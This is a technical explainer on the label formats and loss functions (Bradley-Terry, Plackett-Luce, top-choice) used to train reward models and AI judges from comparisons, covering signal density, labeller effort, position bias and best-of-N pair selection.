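# Pairwise, Listwise and Top-Choice Losses for Training Models That Judge AI Outputs

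## How an evaluator model learns from comparisons

An evaluator model is a machine-learning model that scores, compares or ranks the outputs of other models. Developers train evaluators because no formula can measure qualities such as helpfulness, honesty or sound argument, and because nobody can read every answer an AI system produces. People or another AI system judge a limited number of answers, and the evaluator learns to extend those judgements to answers that no one has looked at.

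Most of these judgements are comparisons, in which a labeller picks the better of two answers, or the best of several, without scoring them. The practice is much older than AI. Bradley (1982) explained in *Paired Comparisons* that it suits experiments, such as tests of taste or smell, where no natural measuring scale is available.

The two main kinds of evaluator are scoring models and judges. A scoring model, often called a reward model in the literature, returns one number per answer. The usual method adds a small linear layer to a language model to turn the network's internal state at the end of the answer into the score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this method in detail. A judge is a language model that reads one or more answers and writes a verdict, often after some written reasoning.

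Four answers to one prompt, labeled A, B, C and D from best to worst, form a candidate set of size K = 4. An evaluator can choose which answer the user sees. With N answers, this is called best-of-N selection. The evaluator can also supply a signal for training the model that produced the answers to write more like A and less like D. Finally, it can check whether even A is good enough to use, which matters most where people cannot easily tell for themselves.

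Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy. In reinforcement learning, each output the policy produces receives a number, the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward from a scoring model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives the typical sequence: pre-train a language model, train a scoring model on human rankings of answers, then fine-tune the language model against the scores. In group-based training, best known from Group Relative Policy Optimization, the trainer samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each by how far its score is above or below the group's average.

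### Label, loss and input

"Pairwise" can describe the question a labeller answers, the loss that training minimises, or the text the evaluator is given when it makes a judgement. Developers choose these separately and combine them freely.

The label is the labeller's judgement. For the four answers above, it might be a pair (B beats D), a top choice (A is the best of the four) or a full order (A, B, C, D). These forms differ in how much information they contain and how much effort they require from the labeller.

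The loss measures how badly the model's current scores fit the labels, and training lowers it. *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Liu, 2009) sorted ranking methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise, names that are still in use. A pointwise loss fits each answer's score to a rating separately. A pairwise loss depends on the margin, the difference between the scores of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. A listwise loss uses the order (or the graded ratings) of a whole candidate set at once. A separate name, top-choice loss, is useful for a loss that rewards the model only for giving the best answer in the set the highest score.

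A label collected in one format can be used with a loss designed for another if it contains enough information. A full ranking of four answers gives six pairs. A label that only identifies A as the best of the four gives three pairs, A over each of B, C and D, but doesn't show how those three compare with each other. Ratings can also be converted to pairs. Lambert notes that when labellers grade the strength of a preference on a scale, the most common practice is to keep only which answer they preferred.

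The input is what the evaluator reads before giving its verdict. A scoring model reads the prompt and a single answer, so its score for A doesn't depend on B, even though it learned from comparisons between the two. A judge can read both answers together. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, contains a question, two answers, and instructions to give a short explanation followed by a verdict for one side or a tie.

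*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) describes RankNet, a Microsoft web-search ranker in which the three choices are not all the same. People rated web pages individually, from 1 for a poor match to 5 for an excellent one. The network was trained on pairs of pages with different ratings, but once trained it scored one page at a time. Its developers judged that running it on pairs would be far too slow for many applications. A search that returns 1,000 pages needs 1,000 scores when pages are scored individually, but contains 499,500 pairs.

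A model that scores answers separately can never rank A over B, B over C and C over A, even if the labels do, because numerical scores always put answers in a consistent order. A model that judges two answers at a time can produce such a cycle. It can also change its verdict when the answers swap places, which is why the MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction to avoid position bias.

### The Bradley-Terry model

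Learning from the label "A beats B" requires a rule that connects scores with outcomes. The standard rule gives every item a positive worth, $w$, and makes the chance of winning a comparison proportional to it:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}$$

Suppose answers A, B, C and D have worths 8, 4, 2 and 1. Then A beats B two times in three and beats D eight times in nine. Labellers will sometimes prefer the worse answer, and will do so more often when two answers are close in worth.

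A neural network outputs numbers that may be negative, so developers set the score $s$ to the logarithm of the worth. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $w_A$ then gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any margin into a probability between 0 and 1. The pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice. With the worths above it is about 0.41 if the labeller prefers A to B and 1.10 if the labeller prefers B.

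The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to all four scores does not change the result, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and comparisons within one prompt do not make its scores comparable with those for other prompts. This is harmless for best-of-N selection but a problem for checking work, because comparisons among four bad answers cannot show that even the best one is bad.

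The Bradley-Terry model's assumptions let it work with little data. Four items form six pairs, which could have six unrelated win rates, but the model has only three free parameters (four worths whose overall scale is arbitrary). Bradley gives the example of a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons, in which nobody compared the third version with the fourth. Their fitted worths were 0.229 and 0.143, so the model still predicts that the third would win about 62% of the time. Such predictions require a chain of comparisons connecting the items. The method also fails if one item wins every time, because raising its score would always improve the fit, so no finite score is best. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, handle such cases by adding imaginary comparisons with a hypothetical item, which keeps the worths finite and pulls them towards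 equality.

Scoring models take the method well beyond its use in taste tests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast them with chatbot arenas, in which people vote between the answers of competing models. One arena had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 matches per chatbot. An answer in a scoring model's training set typically appears in only one comparison, and the model must then score answers that appeared in none, so estimating a separate worth for each answer would not work. The network instead learns a function from text to score, and its usefulness depends on whether that function carries over to new text.

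Sun and colleagues also argue that the predicted probabilities need not be right. If a model's scores are a strictly increasing function of the true ones, it will pick the same best answer. This is enough for selection, but it is less clear that it is enough for training a policy. In group-based training, for instance, the distance between an answer's score and the average normally affects how strongly the optimiser reinforces that answer.

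### The Plackett-Luce model

The rule extends from two answers to four if we assume that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available, an assumption that goes back to Luce's *Individual choice behavior* (1959). A's chance of being the top choice is then its share of the total worth, which is 8/15 in the example. In terms of scores, this share is the softmax function, $e^{s_A}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s}$ over the candidate set.

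A full order follows by repetition. The labeller picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two:

$$P(A, B, C, D) = \frac{8}{15} \times \frac{4}{7} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.20$$

The correct order is the likeliest of the 24 possible ones, and yet a labeller who follows this model produces it only one time in five. For K answers the general formula is

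$$P(\text{order}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{(j)}}}$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the score of the answer in place $k$. Set K = 2 and the product has two factors. The last one is always 1, since only one answer remains, and the first is $e^{s_A}/(e^{s_A} + e^{s_B})$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The negative logarithm of the whole product is a listwise loss, and the negative logarithm of the first factor alone is a top-choice loss. The formula also works for incomplete rankings, provided the denominators include the right answers. Turner and colleagues distinguish two cases. If a labeller names the best two of four answers, the unranked answers still count as losers and stay in the denominators. If the labeller saw only A, B and C, D must not appear in the formula.

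The Plackett-Luce model can also be derived by assuming that the labeller has one fixed scale, perceives each answer's true score on it plus a random error, and sorts the answers by these perceived scores. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the resulting orders follow Plackett-Luce exactly. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to describe its preference data.

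Luce's assumption is known to fail when the candidate set contains near copies. If a near copy of A, also with worth 8, is added to the set, the formula cuts B's chance of being the top choice from 4/15 to 4/23, although a labeller who liked B best has no reason to change their mind. This matters in practice because candidate sets that developers sample from a single policy can easily contain near copies.

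### From taste tests to language models

By Bradley's account, Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the pairwise model first, in 1929, for chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952 through work on food tasting. (Sun and colleagues say its original purpose was ranking sports teams, which does not match what Bradley wrote.) In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each taster compared each pair of diets five times. The first taster preferred the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second preferred them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled counts of 8, 12 and 10 make the diets look nearly equal and hide the tasters' sharp disagreement about the first one. Training a scoring model on many labellers' comparisons at once can hide disagreement in the same way.

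Luce's axiom followed in 1959. Plackett's *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975) defined a probability distribution over all possible orders of a set of objects and applied it to election data.

Web search brought these ideas into machine learning. Microsoft began work on RankNet in 2004. The network trained in a couple of hours on one machine, while the previous system had needed several days and a cluster. RankNet used the same sigmoid of a score difference, but Chris Burges and colleagues also allowed target probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which no finite worths can reproduce. In Microsoft Research's *RankNet* retrospective, Burges recalled that the pairwise loss placed much of its emphasis on pages far down the ranking and too little on the few links that users saw.

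In *Learning to Rank*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) made the more general objection that training on pairs ignores the fact that ranking is a prediction about a list. Their method, ListNet, used whole lists as training examples. ListMLE, introduced in 2008, used the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability as its loss. According to the abstract on Paper Digest, ListMLE's developers claimed that this loss had better mathematical properties than ListNet's.

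Research on AI systems later used the same kinds of labels, starting with pairs. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game, then trained a scoring model on those choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI collected top choices for text. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the loss was the softmax over those four.

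Long Ouyang and colleagues collected full rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt for InstructGPT in 2022, but they kept the pairwise loss and split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and shuffling them into the data as if they were independent made the scoring model overfit. According to Lambert, the team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaging their losses, so that a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four.

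Zhu and colleagues analysed fitting the full Plackett-Luce formula to such rankings instead, and the developers of Starling, an early family of open chat models, trained their scoring model that way. The older Bradley-Terry scoring model is still the most common kind in Lambert's account, and none of the many published changes to its loss has become standard.

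## Choosing what to ask the labeller: a pair, the best answer or a full order

A full order can give the evaluator more to learn from than a pair or a top choice, but the labeller needs more time to produce it and has more chances to make mistakes.

Signal density is how much information a label can give the model, measured per prompt or per judgement. Which type of label scores higher can depend on the measure, because a full order covers only one prompt but requires many judgements from the labeller.

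### Counting bits

A label with N possible outcomes carries at most log₂ N bits of information, and it reaches that limit when all the outcomes are equally likely beforehand. One bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. A pair has two possible outcomes, a top choice among K answers has K, and a full order of K answers has K! (K × (K − 1) × ... × 1), so the limits are 1, log₂ K and log₂(K!) bits.

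| Label | Possible outcomes | Most bits, K = 4 | Most bits, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Top choice | K | 2 | 3 |
| Best and worst | K(K − 1) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Full order | K! | 4.6 | 15.3 |

The third row is best-worst scaling, in which the labeller names the best and the worst item in a set. With four items, those two picks give the order of five of the six pairs, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*.

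Real labels carry less information than the maximums in the table because part of the outcome is usually predictable and labellers make random errors. If an evaluator already expects the four answers from the previous section to win in proportion to worths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the maximum drops from 2 bits to 1.6 for a top choice and from 4.6 to 3.8 for a full order. For a pairwise comparison of A and D, it is only half a bit. If two answers are equally good, the verdict is random, and the model learns little from it except that they may be close. A label carries the full amount in the table when nobody can predict which answer will win but a labeller who reads the answers can tell which is better.

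A full order of eight answers gives far more information per prompt than a pair does, but no more per judgement. Each comparison of two answers gives at most one bit of information, so a labeller who sorts eight answers by comparing them two at a time may need at least 16 comparisons. The advantage of a full order is that the labeller can make all those comparisons after reading each answer once.

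### Why 28 pairs are not 28 labels

A ranking of eight answers gives 28 pairs, but they carry less information than 28 unrelated comparisons because some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the pair A over C adds nothing. Unrelated comparisons could come out in about 268 million ways, and only 40,320 of those are consistent with an order. The 28 pairs therefore carry 15.3 bits together, or a little over half a bit each.

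The 28 results also share errors. A labeller who follows the Plackett-Luce model perceives each answer only once, so an error about A affects all seven pairs that contain A. Training with a loss that treats the results as independent evidence will make the model too confident. This is consistent with the overfitting that the InstructGPT team saw when it shuffled such pairs into its data.

However, pairs with no answer in common have independent results in a Plackett-Luce ranking, a fact that Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. With eight answers, for example, the results for A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H are independent because each depends only on the errors for its own two answers. Each result also follows the Bradley-Terry formula. A ranking of K answers thus contains K/2 independent comparisons (rounded down). All 28 pairs from the eight answers can be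 divided into seven such sets of four, but the sets are not independent of one another.

Wang and colleagues proved that ranking K items at a time can cut the number of queries by a factor of about K, as long as K is small. In the proof, a labeller ranks many copies of the same two items, and each pair of copies counts as a new comparison. They warn that the gain may be an artifact of their statistical model, since one person is unlikely to judge the copies independently. A milder form of this problem arises when a labeller compares four different pairs of answers to the same prompt, because a labeller who has misunderstood the prompt will make related mistakes in all of them.

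### Winners and longer rankings in theory

*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) addresses whether it helps to show the labeller more answers and still ask only for the best. It studies a learner that has to rank n items with unknown worths, scaled so that the best item's worth is 1. In each round, the learner picks k items and sees one winner, drawn at random by the Plackett-Luce formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, its final order must not reverse any two items whose worths differ by ε or more.

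With winner-only feedback, the number of rounds needed grows as

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{n}{\delta}$$

and k does not appear in it. Sets of eight give no better rate than pairs. If the labeller instead ranks the top m items of each set, the number falls by a factor of m. Saha and Gopalan proved that no algorithm can do better with winners alone, and proved the same for top-m rankings across a broad class of algorithms. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) they found the same pattern for the easier task of finding one near-best item, and explained that competition within a larger set cancels the benefit of testing more items at once.

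Suppose there are 64 answers of nearly equal quality, and the learner wants to compare one of them, the reference, with each of the other 63. With pairs, this takes 63 queries. With sets of eight, the learner needs nine sets, each containing the reference and seven other answers. But a query compares a particular answer with the reference only if the labeller picks one of those two as the best, which happens about one time in four. Each set therefore needs about four queries, for a total of 36. Larger sets lower the total further, but never below half of 63. The theory ignores constant factors of this kind.

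This is consistent with the bit counts, which give a top choice among eight three times the capacity of a pair, because those counts are upper limits that assume a labeller who makes no errors. In the theory's hard cases, the items are of nearly equal worth, so the winner is close to random. Saha and Gopalan's *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) showed that when one item is far better than the rest, larger sets cut the number of winner-only queries by up to a factor of k. Asking for a top choice is therefore an efficient way to find an outstanding answer, but it works poorly for separating answers of nearly equal quality.

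Asking only for the best answer is also a poor way to rank weak answers. Saha and Gopalan set their error tolerance on worths, so items with worths of 0.02 and 0.01 are almost tied and an algorithm may reverse them without penalty, although a labeller would prefer the first two times in three. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) set the tolerance, ε, on scores instead, which in the Plackett-Luce model are logarithms of worth. They assumed that the labeller sees the whole set each time, and allowed a wide family of error distributions, including the normal. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the worst case needs V/ε² full rankings, where V is the variance of the labeller's errors. If the labeller names only the winner, it needs V/(P_min ε²) labels, where P_min is the weakest item's chance of winning.

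In the example with worths 8, 4, 2 and 1, D wins one time in 15, so the bound for winner-only labels is 15 times as large. If D's worth were 0.1, the bound would be 141 times as large. This matters when an evaluator must tell a bad answer from a dangerous one, but not when it only has to pick the best answer.

All these results assume fixed worths and independent errors, and Saha and Gopalan's also require labellers to follow Plackett-Luce exactly. They are stated in numbers of queries, so ranking eight items counts the same as comparing two. The learner can query the same item repeatedly, and in Saha and Gopalan's work it chooses each set based on earlier labels. Training data for a scoring model is rarely like this because most answers appear in only one comparison. The theory is better evidence that longer rankings help than of how much they help.

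### Time per label

Counting queries flatters full orders, because people take longer to produce them. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people recruited online as they either picked the most positive word from a list or ranked the whole list. Both tasks also included marking words as positive or negative. With 83 participants for picking and 63 for ranking, the fitted times in seconds for K words were

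$$t_{\text{pick}} = 4.01 + 0.63K \qquad t_{\text{rank}} = -0.32 + 4.41K$$

Picking one of four words took 6.5 seconds, while ranking all four took 17.3 seconds. Each extra word added seven times as much time to ranking as to picking.

Including the positive-or-negative marks, a pick from four words carries at most 3 bits and a ranking carries at most log₂ 5!, or 6.9 bits. (The paper's table lists about 4.3 bits for the ranking, which does not match its formula.) The rates are nearly equal despite the large difference per label, at 0.46 bits per second for picking and 0.40 for ranking.

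Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also trained a classifier with simulated annotators based on human ratings. It needed 468 picks or 191 rankings, with four words in each set, to reach 75% accuracy. At the measured speeds, that is about 51 minutes of picking or 55 of ranking. Ranking did better on their estimates of information per second, which allow for labeller noise. It beat picking at every set size and kept improving up to ten words, while picking was best with three. But when they changed the assumed response times, the best query became a pick from two words.

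Most AI answers, unlike single words, take time to read. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds to do a much richer task that included marking the passages they liked and disliked. The difference was probably small because even the simple choice required reading a hard question and both answers carefully.

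If reading takes most of the time, the useful measure is bits per answer read. A labeller who reads eight answers can judge four separate pairs (at most 4 bits), name one winner (3 bits) or give a full order (15.3 bits). The full order's advantage depends on sorting being quick compared with reading. Sorting may be slow, because few people can keep eight long answers in mind without rereading some. Published timings of people ranking long answers are scarce.

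Researchers sometimes fill this gap with an assumption. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) counts a pair as one unit of effort and a ranking of k items as k units, while noting that k log k would also be reasonable. A ranking of eight gives up to 1.9 bits per unit if it counts as k units and up to 0.6 if it counts as k log k (with base-2 logarithms), compared with up to 1 for a pair.

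Group judgements work better for material that people can take in at a glance. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that sorts videos of simulated robots into clusters. The user then says which of two groups is closer to the desired behaviour. In an evaluation with experts, the interface collected 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison. The gain in information is probably smaller, because a mistake in one group judgement affects all the preferences derived from it.

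An AI labeller can rank several outputs in one call, and it does not get tired over thousands of calls. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had an OpenAI model rank three, four or five images of a robot arm in a single call. Their simplest pairwise method also used one call, but to compare only two images. They did not assume that longer lists would be better, because a longer list is more likely to include images that are hard to tell apart.

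### Errors, ties and agreement

How many comparisons a mistake affects depends on the type of label and the size of the mistake. A labeller who misjudges a single pair produces one wrong comparison. A labeller who misreads the best of eight answers and ranks it last gets all seven pairs that contain it wrong, while swapping two neighbours in the order reverses only one pair. If the labeller is asked only for the best answer and names the second-best, six of the seven implied pairs are still right.

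Middle ranks are less reliable than the first and last. In the example with worths 8, 4, 2 and 1, a labeller who follows the Plackett-Luce model puts A first 53% of the time and D last 60% of the time, but B second only 36% of the time and C third only 38%. Best-worst scaling avoids much of this problem by leaving the middle unordered, but it can be slow. *Baby Bear* (2024) cites an earlier finding that it takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning items to categories.

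Most studies of human agreement test comparisons against ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality by comparing pairs and by giving ratings. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs and 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. Much of the problem with ratings was that people used the scale differently. Some gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and others did so 81% of the time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad likewise found best-worst scaling more reliable than rating scales, most clearly when the total number of annotations was at most about five times the number of items.

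Few studies directly compare how often labellers agree on pairs, top choices and full orders, and the raw agreement rates would be misleading. Two labellers with identical tastes who both follow the Plackett-Luce model with the worths above would agree on A against B 56% of the time, on the best of four 38% of the time, and on the full order 10% of the time. A low rate of identical rankings therefore does not show that labellers disagree about quality.

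Allowing ties raises the most information a labeller can give by comparing a pair from 1 bit to 1.6, but labellers use ties unevenly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts' tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, perhaps because they were overlooking real differences. Clear instructions seem to help. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs under a detailed protocol with four possible labels, two of which were kinds of tie. All three chose the same label for 70 pairs, and their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71.

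AI labellers have a different weakness, position bias. Research cited in *DIAL* (2026) found that the strength of this bias varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Pairwise AI labels can still be useful. In *SABER-Math* (2026), a test of mathematical search, an AI judge comparing two results at a time agreed with human annotators on 78% of 200 comparisons.

Position bias can be much worse when a model ranks a whole list. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which two open models ranked all the responses in one call, after the responses had been shuffled. In the worst setting, one model put the first response it saw in last place 72.5% of the time. In other settings the figure was as low as 4%. Both models had around 70 billion parameters and are well behind the best current systems. Newer judges may do better, but the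 check is worth repeating for any model that produces rankings. A developer can show a pair in both possible orders with two calls, whereas a list of five has 120 orders.

### When to use each label

Pairs are the safest choice for long answers, inexperienced labellers and AI judges that are sensitive to order. They also spread the labeller's reading over more prompts, since eight answers can cover four prompts with a pair each, or one prompt with a ranking of eight. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, offers some further support with its analysis of the HelpSteer3 dataset, which found that two-way preferences already held most of the information needed to recover the overall preference, and that scores and written comments added little. However, the test favoured pairs because its target was itself a preference, and the survey concludes that finding where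 a chain of reasoning goes wrong requires richer feedback.

Asking for a top choice makes sense where people are choosing anyway, as when someone clicks a search result, because the label then requires no extra effort from the user. It also suits short items, sets in which one answer is likely to stand out, and evaluators used only for best-of-N selection. It is a weak basis for training an evaluator that must distinguish among poor answers.

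Full orders are worth collecting when the labeller has to read every answer anyway, the set is small, and the differences between middling answers are large enough to see. A developer can also reduce a full order to pairs or a top choice later. For larger sets, tiers are a good compromise. A labeller who picks the best two and the worst two of eight answers, and leaves the other four unsorted, still provides up to 8.7 of the possible 15.3 bits of information.

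## Choosing which answers to compare

A developer who collects pairs must decide which two answers to show the labeller. Eight answers to a prompt form 28 pairs, and an evaluator learns much more from some pairs than from others. The informativeness of a comparison is how much the evaluator learns from its result. The form of label limits how many bits a comparison can provide, but its informativeness within that limit depends on which answers are compared.

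### The information in one pair

The standard measure is Fisher information, which determines how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. If the better answer wins with probability $p$ under the Bradley-Terry model, one label carries $p(1-p)$ units of information about the margin. That is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.95. After n independent comparisons of the same pair, the typical error in the estimated margin is about

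$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

Matching the precision of 100 comparisons of an even pair therefore takes 278 comparisons at p = 0.9, or 526 at p = 0.95. Changing the margin of a lopsided pair has little effect on the results. Raising it from 2.9 to 3.5 changes about 2 results in 100, while raising an even pair's margin from 0 to 0.6 changes about 15.

In a scoring model, one set of weights on the features that the network computes from an answer has to serve every pair. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information that a set of pairs carries about those weights:

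$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$. Two nearly identical answers are about equally likely to be preferred, but their features barely differ, so comparing them provides almost no information.

The formula also shows that an evenly matched pair is rarely the best choice. Suppose the score is a single feature multiplied by an unknown weight. The information about the weight is then $d^2p(1-p)$, which peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. Real networks have thousands of features, so this figure is only an illustration, but it helps explain why Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward.

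Sun and colleagues derived an error bound for predicted margins that grows with 1/[p(1 − p)], and concluded that labellers should compare answers of similar quality. Yet in their experiments, training on such pairs often failed to produce a useful scoring model. They used a strong scoring model in place of a labeller to rank ten answers to each prompt. Training on the two middle-ranked answers worked badly, while training on the best and the worst worked well.

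Comparing answers to different prompts undid much of the damage, probably because such answers can differ in content even when their scores are similar. The average score gap between random answers to the same prompt was about as small as the gap in middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary data collection may have the same problem. However, comparing answers to different prompts may be harder for people than for a scoring model.

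### Pairs made from the best of N

One way to avoid near ties is to sample N answers, pick the best and pair it with a weaker one. In best-vs-random data, the rejected answer is chosen at random from the other N − 1. In best-vs-worst data, it is the worst of the set. With N = 2, both methods reduce to an ordinary pair.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a scoring model learns from such pairs. They assumed an oracle, a labeller who always identifies the best answer correctly. They began with a simpler variant in which the rejected answer is a fresh, independent sample from the base distribution, meaning the distribution that produced the candidates. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss then leads to the score

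$$r(y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best of }N}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Answer A is chosen and B rejected with probability proportional to $P_{\text{best of }N}(A)\,P_{\text{base}}(B)$, and the reverse happens with probability proportional to $P_{\text{best of }N}(B)\,P_{\text{base}}(A)$. The ratio of the two is the odds that A beats B in a Bradley-Terry model where each answer's worth is $P_{\text{best of }N}/P_{\text{base}}$. The data look noisy even though the oracle makes no errors, because the independent sample is always the rejected answer but is sometimes better than the best of the N.

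Suppose there are five possible answers, each with a 20% chance of being sampled. The middle answer is the best of four if all four samples are in the bottom three but not all are in the bottom two, which has probability $0.6^4 - 0.4^4$, or 10.4%. The same calculation for the others, from worst to best, gives 0.2%, 2.4%, 28% and 59%. Dividing each by 20% and taking logarithms gives the scores, which have these gaps:

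| Rejected answer | Worst to 4th | 4th to 3rd | 3rd to 2nd | 2nd to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sample, N = 2 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Independent sample, N = 4 | 2.71 | 1.47 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Worst of an independent set, N = 4 | 3.45 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 3.45 |

Pukdee and colleagues prove in general that the order is always right. But the gaps between answers depend entirely on the sampling procedure, so a developer who reads them as differences in quality will be misled. With N = 4 and an independent rejected answer, for example, the gap between the two worst answers is 2.71 whether the worst one is slightly clumsy or dangerous.

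In the practical variants, both answers come from the same set, so the chosen one is always better. The model can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between their scores, and no finite scores minimize it, so what the model learns depends on how far apart its scores can get. The Bradley-Terry model has the same problem when one item wins every time.

Pukdee and colleagues show that if the scores have a fixed cap, the practical variants approach the independent ones as N grows. The mean squared difference in margins shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for best-vs-random data, and exponentially for best-vs-worst. The independent variant is distinguished by its reversed pairs, in which an independent sample beats the best of N. With many possible answers, this happens one time in N + 1, so reversed pairs fall from a third of the data at N = 2 to 6% at N = 16. The result is not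 very informative for small N, and its assumption fails at large N because the log-ratio score will exceed any fixed cap.

### What larger N does to the middle answers

Increasing N widens every margin but also concentrates the comparisons on a few answers. In the five-answer example with best-vs-random data, each of the ten possible pairs makes up 10% of the data at N = 2. At N = 4, pairs that include the best answer rise from 40% to 61% of the data, and pairs among the worst three fall from 30% to 11%. At N = 16, these shares are 97% and about 0.02%. As N grows, best-vs-worst data come to consist almost entirely of comparisons between the best answer and the worst.

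Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\right]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions the model could learn, and $\Delta$ is the margin each gives to a pair. When connectivity is low, two functions can agree on nearly all training pairs and still disagree on the pairs that matter in use.

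The lower bound on connectivity falls exponentially with N, but for the independent variant, connectivity itself falls much less. Suppose each of the five answers has its own free score and testing weights all pairs equally. Connectivity is 1 if the training pairs are spread evenly, and falls only to 0.5 as N grows without limit, because every weaker answer is still compared with the best one. However, the weaker answers lose nearly all of those comparisons, so the results carry little information about how they compare with one another.

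Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar's earlier *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) contains evidence that both margin and connectivity matter. In a simulation, connectivity fell when the rejected answers were too easy or too hard to beat. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

The same three researchers then trained scoring models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following prompts. HH-RLHF had wider margins than SHP (10.8 against 8.8) but less than a quarter of the connectivity, and the model trained on it was less accurate (74.0% against 78.4%). UltraFeedback's training data had the widest margins and the second-highest connectivity, and the model trained on it reached 82.2% accuracy. That data also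 had the advantage of matching the test, and four datasets are too few to separate the two effects.

For best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and connectivity in a single guarantee. For any threshold $k > 0$, with high probability,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\left(\left|\log\frac{F(A)}{F(B)}\right| \ge k + \frac{M}{N}\right) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}(n)}{N^2 k^2 \lambda}$$

$F(A)$ is the share of the base distribution that is no better than A, and the probability is over the test pairs. $\text{Comp}(n)$ is a complexity term that shrinks as the number of labelled pairs, n, grows, and M and D are constants. Increasing N helps through N² but hurts through λ. When n is large, the last term is already small, so increasing N helps less.

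The guarantee supports large N less than it appears to. Its complexity term contains a factor of 1/[p(1 − p)], evaluated at the widest margin the model is allowed to express, and that margin must grow with N for the model to fit the target. In the five-answer example, this factor is at least 11 at N = 2 and at least 371 at N = 4. It rises more than 30-fold while N² rises fourfold. The case for larger N therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

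### Choosing N and the source of the answers

In a simulation with 16 possible answers, Pukdee and colleagues found the predicted reversal. Larger N gave better accuracy when labelled pairs were scarce, but with 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did as well or better. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent.

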